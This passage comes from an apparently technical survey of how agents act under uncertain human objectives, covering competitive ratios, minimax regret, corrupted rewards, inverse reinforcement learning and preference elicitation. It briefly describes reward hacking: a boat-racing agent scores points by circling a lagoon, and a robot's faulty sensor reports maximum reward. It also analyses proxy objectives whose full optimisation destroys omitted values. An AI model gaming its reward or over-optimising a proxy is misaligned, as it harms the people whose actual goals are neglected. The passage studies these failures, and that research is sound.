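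An agent that knows the average rewards has the same ratio as one that knows nothing, because in the worst case the averages give it no reason to prefer one course of action to another. For example, someone told that a prize is equally likely to be behind any of ten doors is no better at finding it than someone told nothing.

The formula allows objectives that depend on time, such as wanting to be at the station at five o'clock. If the designer can rule these out, the guarantee improves. The same two lines then apply to the expected number of times that the agent takes an action in a state over the whole episode, divided by the highest number that any policy could achieve. (Merlis and colleagues also give a formula for averages that stay the same over time, but it compares the agent with a stronger rival, because the actual rewards still come and go from step to step.)

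### How low the ratio can go

Merlis and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least the larger of 1/(SAH) and 1/A^H. The proof of the 1/(SAH) bound uses random dictatorship again. There are S × A × H combinations of state, action and step, and for each one some policy maximises the probability of reaching it. An agent that picks one of these policies at random reaches every combination with at least 1/(SAH) of its maximum probability.

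For the other floor, they work backwards from the last step and show that each step multiplies the clairvoyant's advantage by at most A. A quicker argument is that an agent acting uniformly at random makes the same H choices as any given policy with probability 1/A^H, so it reaches any outcome at least 1/A^H times as often as that policy does.

With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, 1/(SAH) is 1/8,000 and 1/A^H is about one in a trillion, so the agent can guarantee 1/8,000. 1/A^H is the larger guarantee only for short tasks. With 3 steps, it is 1/64, while 1/(SAH) is 1/1,200. If objectives cannot depend on time, the agent has only S × A state-action pairs to cover, and the guarantee for the 20-step task rises to 1/400.

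Merlis and colleagues construct an environment, the delayed tree, which shows that the guaranteed ratio can't be much higher in general. The agent starts at the root of a tree, where it can wait or go down a branch. Once it leaves the root, it can't stop until it reaches a leaf, where it takes one last action and the task ends. Only the actions at the leaves can give a reward.

With 4 actions per state and a tree four levels deep, there are 48 leaves and 192 possible final actions. If the task lasts 20 steps, the agent can arrive at any of 17 different times, which makes 3,264 combinations of final action and time. The agent can bring about only one of them, so at least one must have a probability of 1/3,264 or less. A clairvoyant could bring that combination about for certain, so the true ratio is at most 1/3,264. The environment has 65 states, so the general floor is 1/5,200.

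Much of the difficulty comes from timing. The agent knows neither which leaf it should reach nor when it should reach it. If the timing doesn't matter, the waiting action makes no difference, and the leaves alone limit the ratio to 1/192.

### Easier environments

Most environments allow a better guarantee than the delayed tree. In the simplest case, actions earn rewards but don't affect the next state. The agent then only has to choose uniformly at random at every step to guarantee a ratio of 1/A.

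In a chain, the agent can move one place forward at each step or take one of A − 1 exits, after which it stays in a final state. With 4 actions and 20 steps there are 60 exits along the way, and the agent can take only one, so the ratio is at most 1/60. Objectives that reward the other actions lower it slightly, to exactly 1/62. In general the ratio is of order 1/(AH). The number of states doesn't appear separately because the agent can reach any place on the chain just by moving forward. (The chain is also the setting of prophet inequalities, in which the agent sees each reward as it comes to it.)

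In a grid, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and moves up or right until it reaches the top-right corner. Merlis and colleagues show that the ratio it can guarantee is of order 1/H. Their policy spreads the agent's probability along the bottom row and the left-hand column, then sends it in straight lines across the grid, so that every move has at least a minimum probability. On a 10 × 10 grid, this minimum is 1/18. No policy can do better, because at the ninth step the agent makes only one of 18 possible moves, two from each of the nine squares it may be in.

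| Environment | Size of the ratio | Example | Ratio in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions do not affect the state | 1/A | A = 4 | 1/4 |
| Grid | order 1/H | S = 100, A = 2, H = 19 | 1/18 |
| Chain | order 1/(AH) | A = 4, H = 20 | 1/62 |
| Delayed tree | close to 1/(SAH) | S = 65, A = 4, H = 20 | between 1/5,200 and 1/3,264 |
| Floor for long tasks | 1/(SAH) | S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 | 1/8,000 |

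For the grid in the table, the general floor would be 1/3,800, so the floor can understate the true ratio by a factor of more than 200. A designer who knows the environment should calculate the ratio instead of relying on the floor. The calculation is again a linear program, although it has a constraint for every combination of state, action and step.

### Two assumptions that help

Merlis and colleagues consider two kinds of assumption that raise the ratio. One is that rewards are dense, meaning that every action earns at least 1/C of the highest reward available in its state. An agent can then collect rewards on the way to better ones. Against a rival that sees only the rewards in its current state, the ratio is at least 1/(AC), however long the task lasts.

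With a fixed unknown objective, the rival knows the objective from the start, but the density assumption still improves the agent's guarantee. The agent only has to reach the right state, since a wrong action there reduces its reward by at most a factor of C. In the chain, it can take an exit at the first step half the time and otherwise go to the end, which gives it at least half the maximum chance of being in any state at any step. That guarantees a ratio of 1/(2C), or 1/4 for C = 2, compared with 1/62 without the assumption.

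Density helps much less in the grid, because the hard part is finding the right square and density doesn't help with that. At the tenth step the agent may be in any of ten squares, so the ratio is at most 1/10 even if all the actions in a square are equally good.

The other assumption, from *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023), limits the agent's control over the state. Whatever the agent does, no state is more than C times as likely to come next as under a uniform draw. From this, Merlis and colleagues infer a ratio of at least 1/(CAH), which no longer depends on the number of states. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and C = 2, the ratio is at least 1/160.

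A direct calculation gives a better figure, roughly 1/8. After the first step, every policy puts the agent in a given state with probability between 0.0099 and 0.02. An agent that chooses uniformly among the 4 actions is therefore in each state with at least about half the maximum probability, and takes each action there a quarter of the time.

This improvement doesn't necessarily make the person better off. The ratio rises partly because the clairvoyant can no longer steer towards what the person wants, which lowers the optimum the agent is measured against. Conversely, if an agent gains four new actions and never uses them, everybody gets what they got before, but the guaranteed ratio falls from 1/8,000 to 1/16,000 because the clairvoyant could now do more. A ratio is therefore a poor way to compare agents with different abilities, or the same agent in different environments, unless the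 optimum is reported alongside it.

### What 1/8,000 means

In the worst case, a person wants one particular thing, gets it with probability 1/8,000, and otherwise gets nothing. The guarantee also puts very few limits on the agent. If a designer accepts half the floor, the agent can use random dictatorship in half its episodes and, in the other half, do anything that causes no negative value.

However, the number is a poor guide to how an agent would do for a typical person, because few people care about only one action at one moment. Suppose the person in the delayed tree doesn't mind when the agent arrives and would be equally happy with any of 48 of the 192 final actions. An agent that chooses among the 192 at random then succeeds a quarter of the time. If every candidate objective is this undemanding, the agent can guarantee a ratio of 1/4 without learning anything about which one is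 true. The very small ratios come from including every non-negative objective in the candidate set, and a designer can improve the guarantee far more by justifying a narrower set than by looking for a better policy.

Ratios this small also depend on the agent receiving no feedback. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the right action earns 10 in total. An agent that never sees its rewards can guarantee an average of only 5, a ratio of 0.5, by choosing at random. An agent that sees them can try one action at random, learn from its reward which action is right, and take that action from then on, for an average of 9.5 and a ratio of 0.95.

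How useful this observation appears depends on the criterion. Suppose the candidate set also includes every blend of the two objectives. Grand-Clément proves that seeing rewards then leaves the maximin value at 5, because the worst case is the even blend, where both actions give a reward of one half and there is nothing to learn. The ratio still rises to 0.95, because the clairvoyant also gets only 5 under the even blend. An agent designed around maximin could therefore see no benefit in learning about the objective, even though learning greatly improves the ratio.

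When an agent can try repeatedly, the formula measures how long a search takes. Its inverse is closely related to the coverability coefficient, which *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced to describe how hard an environment is to learn. The coefficient is based on the best possible spread of data over states and actions, even if no policy could produce it. The formula is limited to spreads that policies can produce, and so is the work of Al-Marjani and colleagues, who treat the problem as a game in which an adversary keeps picking the state-action pair the agent has covered least. In their terms, an agent with a ratio of 1/8,000 needs roughly 8,000 episodes to visit every pair as often, on average, as a single episode aimed at that pair would. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but an assistant that plans somebody's day gets far fewer attempts.

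Merlis and colleagues interpret the ratio as the value of information. If the agent can guarantee 1/8,000, then learning the objective in advance can improve its result by a factor of at most 8,000, and a designer can compare that gain with the effort it would take. The value depends on how early the information arrives. If the rival sees only the rewards for its current step, the floor is 1/(AH), or 1/80 for 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. If it also sees the next step's rewards, the floor is 1/304, and with four steps in view it is 1/4,352. From five steps onwards, the general floor of 1/8,000 applies. Most of the potential gain in this example therefore comes from learning about rewards early enough to reach them.

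Advance information about the environment can help even more. Merlis and colleagues construct a tree in which seeing where each action would lead, one step ahead, improves the result by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Merlis (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information*, provides efficient learning methods for agents that see the rewards or transitions at their current state before they act. When an agent sees transitions several steps ahead, exact planning becomes intractable, according to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (2026). Rewards are easier to plan with, because an agent that knows the whole objective from the start faces an ordinary planning problem.

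## Why do some problems allow no guarantee at all?

The guarantees for an agent that learns nothing assume that no candidate objective gives anything a negative value. Without that assumption, two candidate objectives are enough to eliminate the guarantee completely if one is the exact opposite of the other.

### An objective and its opposite

Suppose the agent planning a day out can also leave the person at home. The person is either the sea-lover or a homebody whose values are the negatives of the sea-lover's.

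| Plan | Value to the sea-lover | Regret | Value to the homebody | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set out for the coast | 8 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Mountains | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The two regrets add up to 8 in every row. To see why, let B and W be the highest and lowest values that any policy attains under an objective R. A policy worth V under R is worth −V under −R, and the best policy under −R is worth −W. So

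regret under R + regret under −R = (B − V) + (V − W) = B − W

At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half the range between best and worst, whatever the agent does, even if it randomises. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) use this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* to prove that when any reward function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

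The same sum also limits the ratio. If scores are scaled so that the worst policy gets zero, a policy with value V under R scores (V − W)/(B − W) under R and (B − V)/(B − W) under −R, where B and W are the best and worst values under R. These scores add up to 1, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. Going to the mountains achieves 1/2 here, but the limit can be lower for larger candidate sets, falling to 1/n when every reward function on n actions is possible.

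A guarantee of 1/2 is also weaker than it sounds. If staying at home counts as zero, any plan that benefits the sea-lover harms the homebody by the same amount. The agent can then guarantee at most 0, which it achieves by leaving the person alone.

### Feedback that may be wrong

One complaint from the homebody would normally settle the matter, but the theorem of Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that receive feedback they cannot trust. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a reward determined by an unknown corruption function. One example is a program trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to score points by circling in a lagoon while losing every race. Another is an imaginary household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

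If every corruption function is possible, feedback doesn't help. For any true reward function R and corruption function C, another possible case has true reward 1 − R and a corruption function that flips this back to R before applying C. The agent observes the same rewards in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two cases add up to t, so the earlier argument about regrets applies.

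Assigning probabilities to the possibilities does not restore a worst-case guarantee. Everitt and colleagues consider an easier problem in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. A Bayesian agent that tries to maximise true reward explores, then settles in the state that seems best. But in another environment that produces exactly the same observations, that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. With n states that might be corrupt, the agent's regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten states. The agent may still do well on average if its probabilities are accurate.

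A guarantee becomes possible again if the agent can learn about a state's reward while in a different state, for example from a supervisor's evaluation. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can assess every state either from one it knows to be safe or from more than 2q different states, in which case it can take a majority vote. Everitt and colleagues prove that some policy then learns the true reward function in a finite expected time, and that the Bayesian agent's regret per step falls to zero. With one corrupt state, assessments from three states are enough. They note that this assumption suits faulty sensors, and that other sources of error, such as an irrational supervisor, probably need different assumptions.

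### Any behaviour fits any objective

An agent could also try to work out what people want by watching what they do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the observer knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so it could learn nothing from further watching. It must explain this behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns reward functions into policies, so it contains all of the person's skills and biases.

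Any reward function can be part of such an explanation, because some planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Suppose someone drives to the coast every Saturday. They might have no desires and an indifferent planner, which would make the trip whatever they wanted. They might instead have a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever they actually do, so that even their wrong turns are what they want. Or they might have an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward function that assigns −1 to whatever they do. All three explanations predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

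More sensible explanations have the same problem. If a planner p and a reward function R produce the observed behaviour, so do −R and a planner that responds to each reward function R′ as p would respond to −R′. Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore leaves both R and −R in the candidate set, so the half-maximal regret result applies.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence suggests he holds the winning pair. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call. Seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help, but interpreting that choice requires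 assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the degenerate explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. In any explanation that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function generates that behaviour. So if the behaviour takes a million bits to describe and applying the planner takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Each of the three degenerate explanations consists of the behaviour itself and a few lines of code. If those lines take 100 bits, all three are within 200 bits of the shortest possible explanation. The opposite of a sensible explanation, which negates both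 the planner and the reward function, is longer than the sensible one by only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how much of each choice is due to bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to account for such details, and for judgements about what is rational, which differ between cultures and can change when someone argues with them. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because a proof would need a precise definition of a sensible explanation, and such a definition would probably already solve the problem.

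Small differences in length don't help with a worst-case guarantee, which has to cover every candidate that remains possible, however unlikely. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, an explanation that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely, but the guarantee still has to cover it. The programming language can also determine which of two opposite explanations is shorter. Taking running time into account doesn't exclude the degenerate explanations either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not combinations that use one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

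### What assumptions about rationality buy

People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They hope that a few such normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, would be enough for an agent to infer the rest.

A weak assumption is enough to distinguish R from −R. Many methods assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so better actions are more likely. If someone chooses the coast over the mountains nine times out of ten, the two values differ by (ln 9)/β, which is 2.2 for β = 1 and 22 for β = 0.1. Assuming that β is positive rules out −R, and choosing its size sets the scale needed to measure regret.

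Behaviour still doesn't determine the zero point that the ratio requires. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward function only up to a potential, even if the person is noisily rational. We can assign any number Φ to each state, then add the current state's Φ minus the discounted expected Φ of the next state to every action's reward, without changing the behaviour that the reward function predicts. Over an episode, these additions cancel except for the starting state's Φ. If the starting state is fixed, every policy's value therefore changes by the same constant, which behaviour can't determine.

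In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that under the standard models of behaviour, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it was learned. They find no such guarantee for new environments. For example, if the road to the coast is open 80 per cent of the time, the sea-lover would behave the same way whether they gave a value of 10 to a day at the coast or a value of 8 to setting out for it, whatever happened next. If the road closes permanently, an agent that has inferred the second reward function will keep driving towards the coast.

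A wrong assumption can do more damage. Skalse and Abate show that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but that even a small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can make the inferred reward function very inaccurate. Most methods assume that people discount each further step by the same factor, but many behavioural studies suggest that their discount rate falls with delay. The data may not reveal this mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that noisy rationality can explain any policy that gives every action some probability, so the method always returns a reward function, whether or not it is the person's own. Modest assumptions make inference possible again, but any guarantee then depends on them, and behaviour alone may be unable to refute them.

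### Objectives that leave something out

Designers can also state an objective directly, and they are then more likely to omit something than to get everything backwards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

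Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement only. This helps at first because it moves the system toward the best possible state, which has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

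The loss can be much larger if the omitted attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that full optimisation of any proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level, under these conditions:

- The true value is continuous and rises with every attribute, and so does the proxy with every attribute it includes.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit more of one means less of another.
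- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the possible states worth at least a given amount always form a compact set.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Even in the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, the system can raise that score by giving up a little of an omitted attribute in exchange for more of an included one. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the acceptable states, and a system that gets close enough to the maximum must end up in an unacceptable one.

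The third condition typically holds when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Suppose two attributes, x and y, can sum to at most 0, and the true value is 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y). A system that maximises only x, starting from x = −2 and y = 2, first raises the true value from −2.25 to 0. By the time x reaches 10, y has fallen to −10 and the true value is about −1,022. If the true value were x + y, trading y for x would do no harm, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

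Unlike half-maximal regret, this result applies only to agents that fully optimise a fixed proxy, so a different design can avoid it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising a suitable proxy increases the true value if the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. Alternatively, a person can keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement as long as those attributes matter more than the rest and the agent changes the world slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If the agent can waste resources, it might destroy a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the maximin choice is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of 0.

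*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. A humanoid robot that acts without any information will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world disastrously. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its average value is below a chosen threshold between the values of these two baselines.

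Their lower bound on the number of bits is the product of two factors. The first measures how far the threshold is above the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. The second is 1 divided by the attainability, the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. If the threshold is 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary objective is worth 0.01 (counting bad outcomes as 0), the first factor is about 2.3 bits. If the attainability is at most one in a million for every outcome, a safe objective then needs at least 2.3 million bits. Much of this information is needed because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to identify a great many acceptable ones.

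The proof assumes that the designer specifies the objective once, without knowing the environment, and that preferences are independent of what turns out to be attainable. Its most doubtful assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that someone loves one beach would not help predict whether they would like the next one. Real preferences have much more structure, so a short description can cover many outcomes. The bound is an average over possible preferences and environments rather than a worst case, but it doesn't show that a safe objective for actual people must be this long.

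Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with limited capabilities can do better than one with no information, however few bits the designer provides, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The agent chooses almost at random among those policies, leaning only slightly towards those its objective favours. The theorem shows that a suitable objective and degree of caution exist, but not how to find them.

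### Agreement among many people

Even if everyone involved is willing to explain what they want, communication takes time. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers N agents, some of them human, who exchange messages about M objectives. The agents agree when, for every objective, any two agents' estimates of its expected value differ by at most ε, with high probability.

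Nayebi proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, N agents must exchange at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits to agree on M objectives within a tolerance of ε. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without errors. Doubling the number of agents quadruples this minimum. Ignoring the unknown constant factor, ten agents with ten objectives and a tolerance of 0.1 need about 3,300 bits, and a thousand agents with a thousand objectives and the same tolerance need about 3.3 billion.

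Nayebi does give a procedure that always reaches agreement, but the guaranteed limit on the number of messages grows with M³ and N⁷. For ten agents, ten objectives and a 10 per cent chance of failure, that limit is at least on the order of 100 trillion messages. The gap between the minimum and this upper limit is narrower for a restricted class of procedures, where the minimum also grows with the number of possible states and with how much the agents' initial beliefs differ.

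Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable", and recommends agreeing on a short list. The lower bound grows in proportion to M and to the square of N, so it supports this conclusion only if the number of objectives or people is itself enormous. It doesn't rule out a guarantee for a small group with a few objectives. Agreement also doesn't show that the shared estimates are correct.

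### A constant ratio or vanishing regret

Sometimes an agent can provide either of two guarantees but not both. Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015) prove this in *A Tale of Two Metrics* for problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses a position and is penalized both for being in the wrong place and for moving. Their competitive ratio compares the agent with a clairvoyant agent that can move at any time, while their regret compares it with the best single position for the whole period. The two guarantees are a competitive ratio that stays below a constant and sublinear regret, meaning that regret per round approaches zero.

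Suppose an assistant books language lessons for someone who usually wants French. The person sometimes prefers Spanish for up to 100 days, but always returns to French for a long time. The assistant loses 1/2 for each day of the wrong language and 1 for each switch. If it ignores an interest in Spanish that lasts 100 days, it loses 50, which is 25 times as much as a clairvoyant assistant would lose by switching to Spanish and back. If the assistant does switch, the person may return to French the next day. The assistant then loses 2 on the two switches and saves 1/2, so it is 1.5 worse off than if it had booked French throughout.

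An assistant that keeps switching can lose 1.5 every time, so its regret grows in proportion to time. One that rarely switches has a ratio that grows with the length of the person's interest in Spanish. Andrew and colleagues prove that randomised methods cannot avoid this conflict either, even when costs are linear and the agent chooses only a single number. (In this version, regret includes the cost of switching.)

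When the choice is a single number, a compromise between competitive ratio and regret is possible. One algorithm randomizes once, at the start, and moves less readily as its parameter θ increases. Over T rounds, it guarantees a ratio of 1 + θ and regret of order T/θ or θ, whichever is larger. With θ = 1, the guaranteed ratio is 2, but regret can grow in proportion to T. With θ = 100 over 10,000 rounds, the regret bound falls to order 100, but the guaranteed ratio rises to 101.

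Regret and the competitive ratio conflict because they compare the agent with different benchmarks and, in some versions, also differ in what the agent sees before it chooses. Andrew and colleagues find that the conflict remains in their standard settings even if both measures use subtraction, so it isn't caused by one of them using division. With a single benchmark whose value grows steadily over time, sublinear regret makes the ratio approach 1, since the ratio falls short of 1 by the regret divided by the benchmark's value. An agent whose principal wants the same thing throughout can therefore aim for both. The conflict matters when people's wants change and changing course carries a large penalty.

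### Where the limits come from

Half-maximal regret arises because the candidate set includes −R, and it disappears once somebody can justify excluding −R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that observation alone cannot justify this, because the missing information is an assumption about how people choose. The agent also lacks information in the results on corrupted rewards, but there it can obtain what it needs if it has enough independent views of each state.

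The proxy-omission theorem and the bound by Marklund and colleagues combine missing information with an agent that pursues a fixed objective too effectively, so either better information or more restraint can help. Nayebi's bound is a price for information and not a barrier to it. (Missing information also underlies the impossibility of avoiding catastrophe without help and the lower bound on distortion.)

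Only the conflict between the ratio and regret comes mainly from the choice of measure, and a designer can resolve it by deciding which benchmark matters.

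## Does bounding regret and asking questions do better?

People who cannot state an objective exactly can often give limits for it. If a day at home is worth 0, the person going on a day out might say that a day at the coast is worth between 0 and 10 and a day in the mountains between 4 and 5. These limits exclude the homebody and the traveller with altitude sickness, so the agent can make some guarantee, which further answers can improve.

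### Computing the policy

The limits leave infinitely many candidate reward functions. Regan and Boutilier nevertheless write the search for the minimax-regret policy as a single program:

minimise δ, subject to V(g, r) − V(π, r) ≤ δ for every policy g and every candidate reward function r

Here π is the agent's policy and g is any rival policy. The smallest δ that satisfies all the constraints is the minimax regret.

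Most of the constraints are redundant. For any reward function only the best rival matters, and a policy's regret is always largest at a corner of the candidate set, where each reward takes one of its two extreme values. But 50 rewards with two limits each still give 2^50 corners, about a quadrillion. Regan and Boutilier therefore add constraints only as needed, alternating between two steps. A master problem finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions. An adversary then searches the whole candidate set for the reward function that gives this policy the largest regret, and adds it to the list. The procedure stops when the adversary can't find a regret larger than the master problem's δ.

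A small change makes the same procedure maximise the competitive ratio. The program now looks for the largest c that satisfies

V(π, r) ≥ c · OPT(r) for every candidate reward function r

For each reward function r, OPT(r) is a fixed number, so the master problem is still a linear program. The adversary searches for the r that maximizes c · OPT(r) − V(π, r), which is the same objective as before except that the optimum is multiplied by c. The procedure stops when this maximum is no longer positive.

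For the day out, both versions finish in three rounds. The list starts empty, so the first policy is arbitrary.

| Round | Policy in the regret version | Policy in the ratio version | Adversary's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always the coast | Always the coast | Coast worth 0, mountains worth 5 |
| 2 | Always the mountains, δ = 0 | Always the mountains, c = 1 | Coast worth 10, mountains worth 4 |
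| 3 | Coast with probability 4/9, δ = 2.2 | Coast with probability 1/3, c = 2/3 | Nothing worse |

The adversary's two replies are the walker and the sea-lover. The agent therefore does no worse when every combination of values within the limits is allowed than when those two people are the only candidates.

### What the calculation costs

The adversary's problem is much harder than the master problem because the adversary chooses both a reward function and the best policy for it, and the value depends on the product of the two. Regan and Boutilier rewrite this as a program with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, which they can solve exactly only for small MDPs. Letting these variables take fractional values is far faster, and the average error was well under 10 per cent. But the simplified adversary may miss the worst reward function, so its result can understate the largest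 regret but never overstate it. A designer who needs a guarantee would still have to run the exact version once, on the final policy.

Oh cites a proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP. Oh's algorithm lists every policy that is optimal for at least one candidate reward function. These policies divide the candidate set into regions, and the algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours until it has visited them all. With 64 states and 5 actions, there could be 5^64 such policies, a 45-digit number. But random problems of that size had about 1,250 on average when the reward function depended on three unknown numbers, and about 10,700 when it depended on four. The calculation is therefore manageable if a few numbers are enough to describe what people might want.

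*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) saves time by letting the adversary choose again at every step, after seeing the agent's action, so that the problem can be solved backwards one step at a time. The paper describes the result as exact when the uncertainty about each action is independent of the rest, but the day out example shows that it can overstate the regret of an agent that randomises. The values of the coast and the mountains are independent in that example, yet an adversary that sees the agent's choice can make the coast worthless whenever the agent sets out for it and wonderful whenever it doesn't. The lowest regret the agent can guarantee is then 4, compared with 2.2 if the person's tastes are fixed beforehand. The method therefore gives a safe but sometimes pessimistic bound. *Adaptive Policy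 Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising regret can be NP-hard even with independent uncertainty, so no shortcut of this kind is likely to be both fast and exact in general.

Ruling out randomisation makes the problem harder to solve. For a finite list of reward functions, a linear program quickly finds the best randomised policy. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding the best deterministic policy for a finite list of candidates is NP-hard when the candidates can differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. They suggest preparing several policies and choosing one when the true candidate becomes known, just before the agent acts. In all their tests, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. Choosing between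 two policies takes only one yes-or-no answer, so even coarse information about the objective can greatly reduce regret.

### Asking about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier use their program to decide what to ask. Each question has the form "Is this reward at least b?", and the answer raises the lower limit on that reward or reduces the upper one. People find such numbers hard to judge, but a choice between gambles can replace the question. Suppose a day at home is worth 0 and the best day imaginable is worth 10. A day in the mountains is worth at least 4.5 if the person would choose it over a gamble with a 45 per cent chance of the best day and a 55 per cent chance of a day at home. The two reference outcomes also provide the common unit needed to measure regret, because every candidate reward function gives them the same values.

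One way to choose questions is to halve the widest remaining interval each time. Regan and Boutilier's better method multiplies each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the adversary's policy, takes that action in that state, and halves the interval with the largest result. A reward that neither policy ever collects has no effect on the current regret, so there is no reason to ask about it yet.

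In the day-out example, the agent never needs to learn the exact value of anything. It starts by asking whether the coast is worth at least 5. If the answer is no, setting out for the coast is worth at most 4, because the road is open only 80 per cent of the time. The mountains are worth at least 4, so going there is certainly optimal and the regret is zero after one question. If the answer is yes, the minimax regret falls from 2.2 to 0.8, and the best guaranteed ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.86. If the agent then learns from a second question that the coast is worth at least 7.5, it should always try the coast.

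Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards. On average, fewer than 100 questions reduced the minimax regret to zero, which proves that the policy is optimal. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest were only needed to prove it. At the end, the reward intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total width. Halving the widest interval each time instead reduced the total width to 16 per cent, but it reduced regret more slowly.

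They also tried a more realistic task, dividing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changes. Each question takes a lot of computation to answer, because it requires finding out how much a server gains from a given allocation. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only about 12 per cent of the task's 900 state-action pairs.

Maximin did worse in both tests. When Regan and Boutilier used maximin to compute policies and choose questions, the questions in the server task covered 68 per cent of the pairs, and the policies were further from optimal. In the random MDPs, the regret-based questions removed more of the relevant uncertainty, and the regret-based method soon achieved higher worst-case values as well, even though maximin maximises worst-case value.

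These results are encouraging, but the answers came from a simulated user who never made mistakes. If a sea-lover carelessly answers no to the first question about the coast, the agent calculates a regret of zero and drives to the mountains every time, at a true loss of 4. Regan and Boutilier leave the handling of inconsistent answers to later work.

### Questions for real people

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to people about a decision with much higher stakes. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, they asked what a policy for allocating donor hearts should aim for. Earlier studies had often asked which of two patients should come first. Here the researchers instead asked participants to compare the overall results of two hypothetical policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival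 after transplants and fairness. They needed about 40 comparisons per participant.

An allocation policy optimised for a single objective, built from participants' answers, achieved a competitive ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.66 for the current US policy. Both ratios compare a policy with the best possible result in hindsight under that same objective. They therefore measure how much performance is lost by not knowing the future, but not how much people would lose if the questions had failed to capture what they want.

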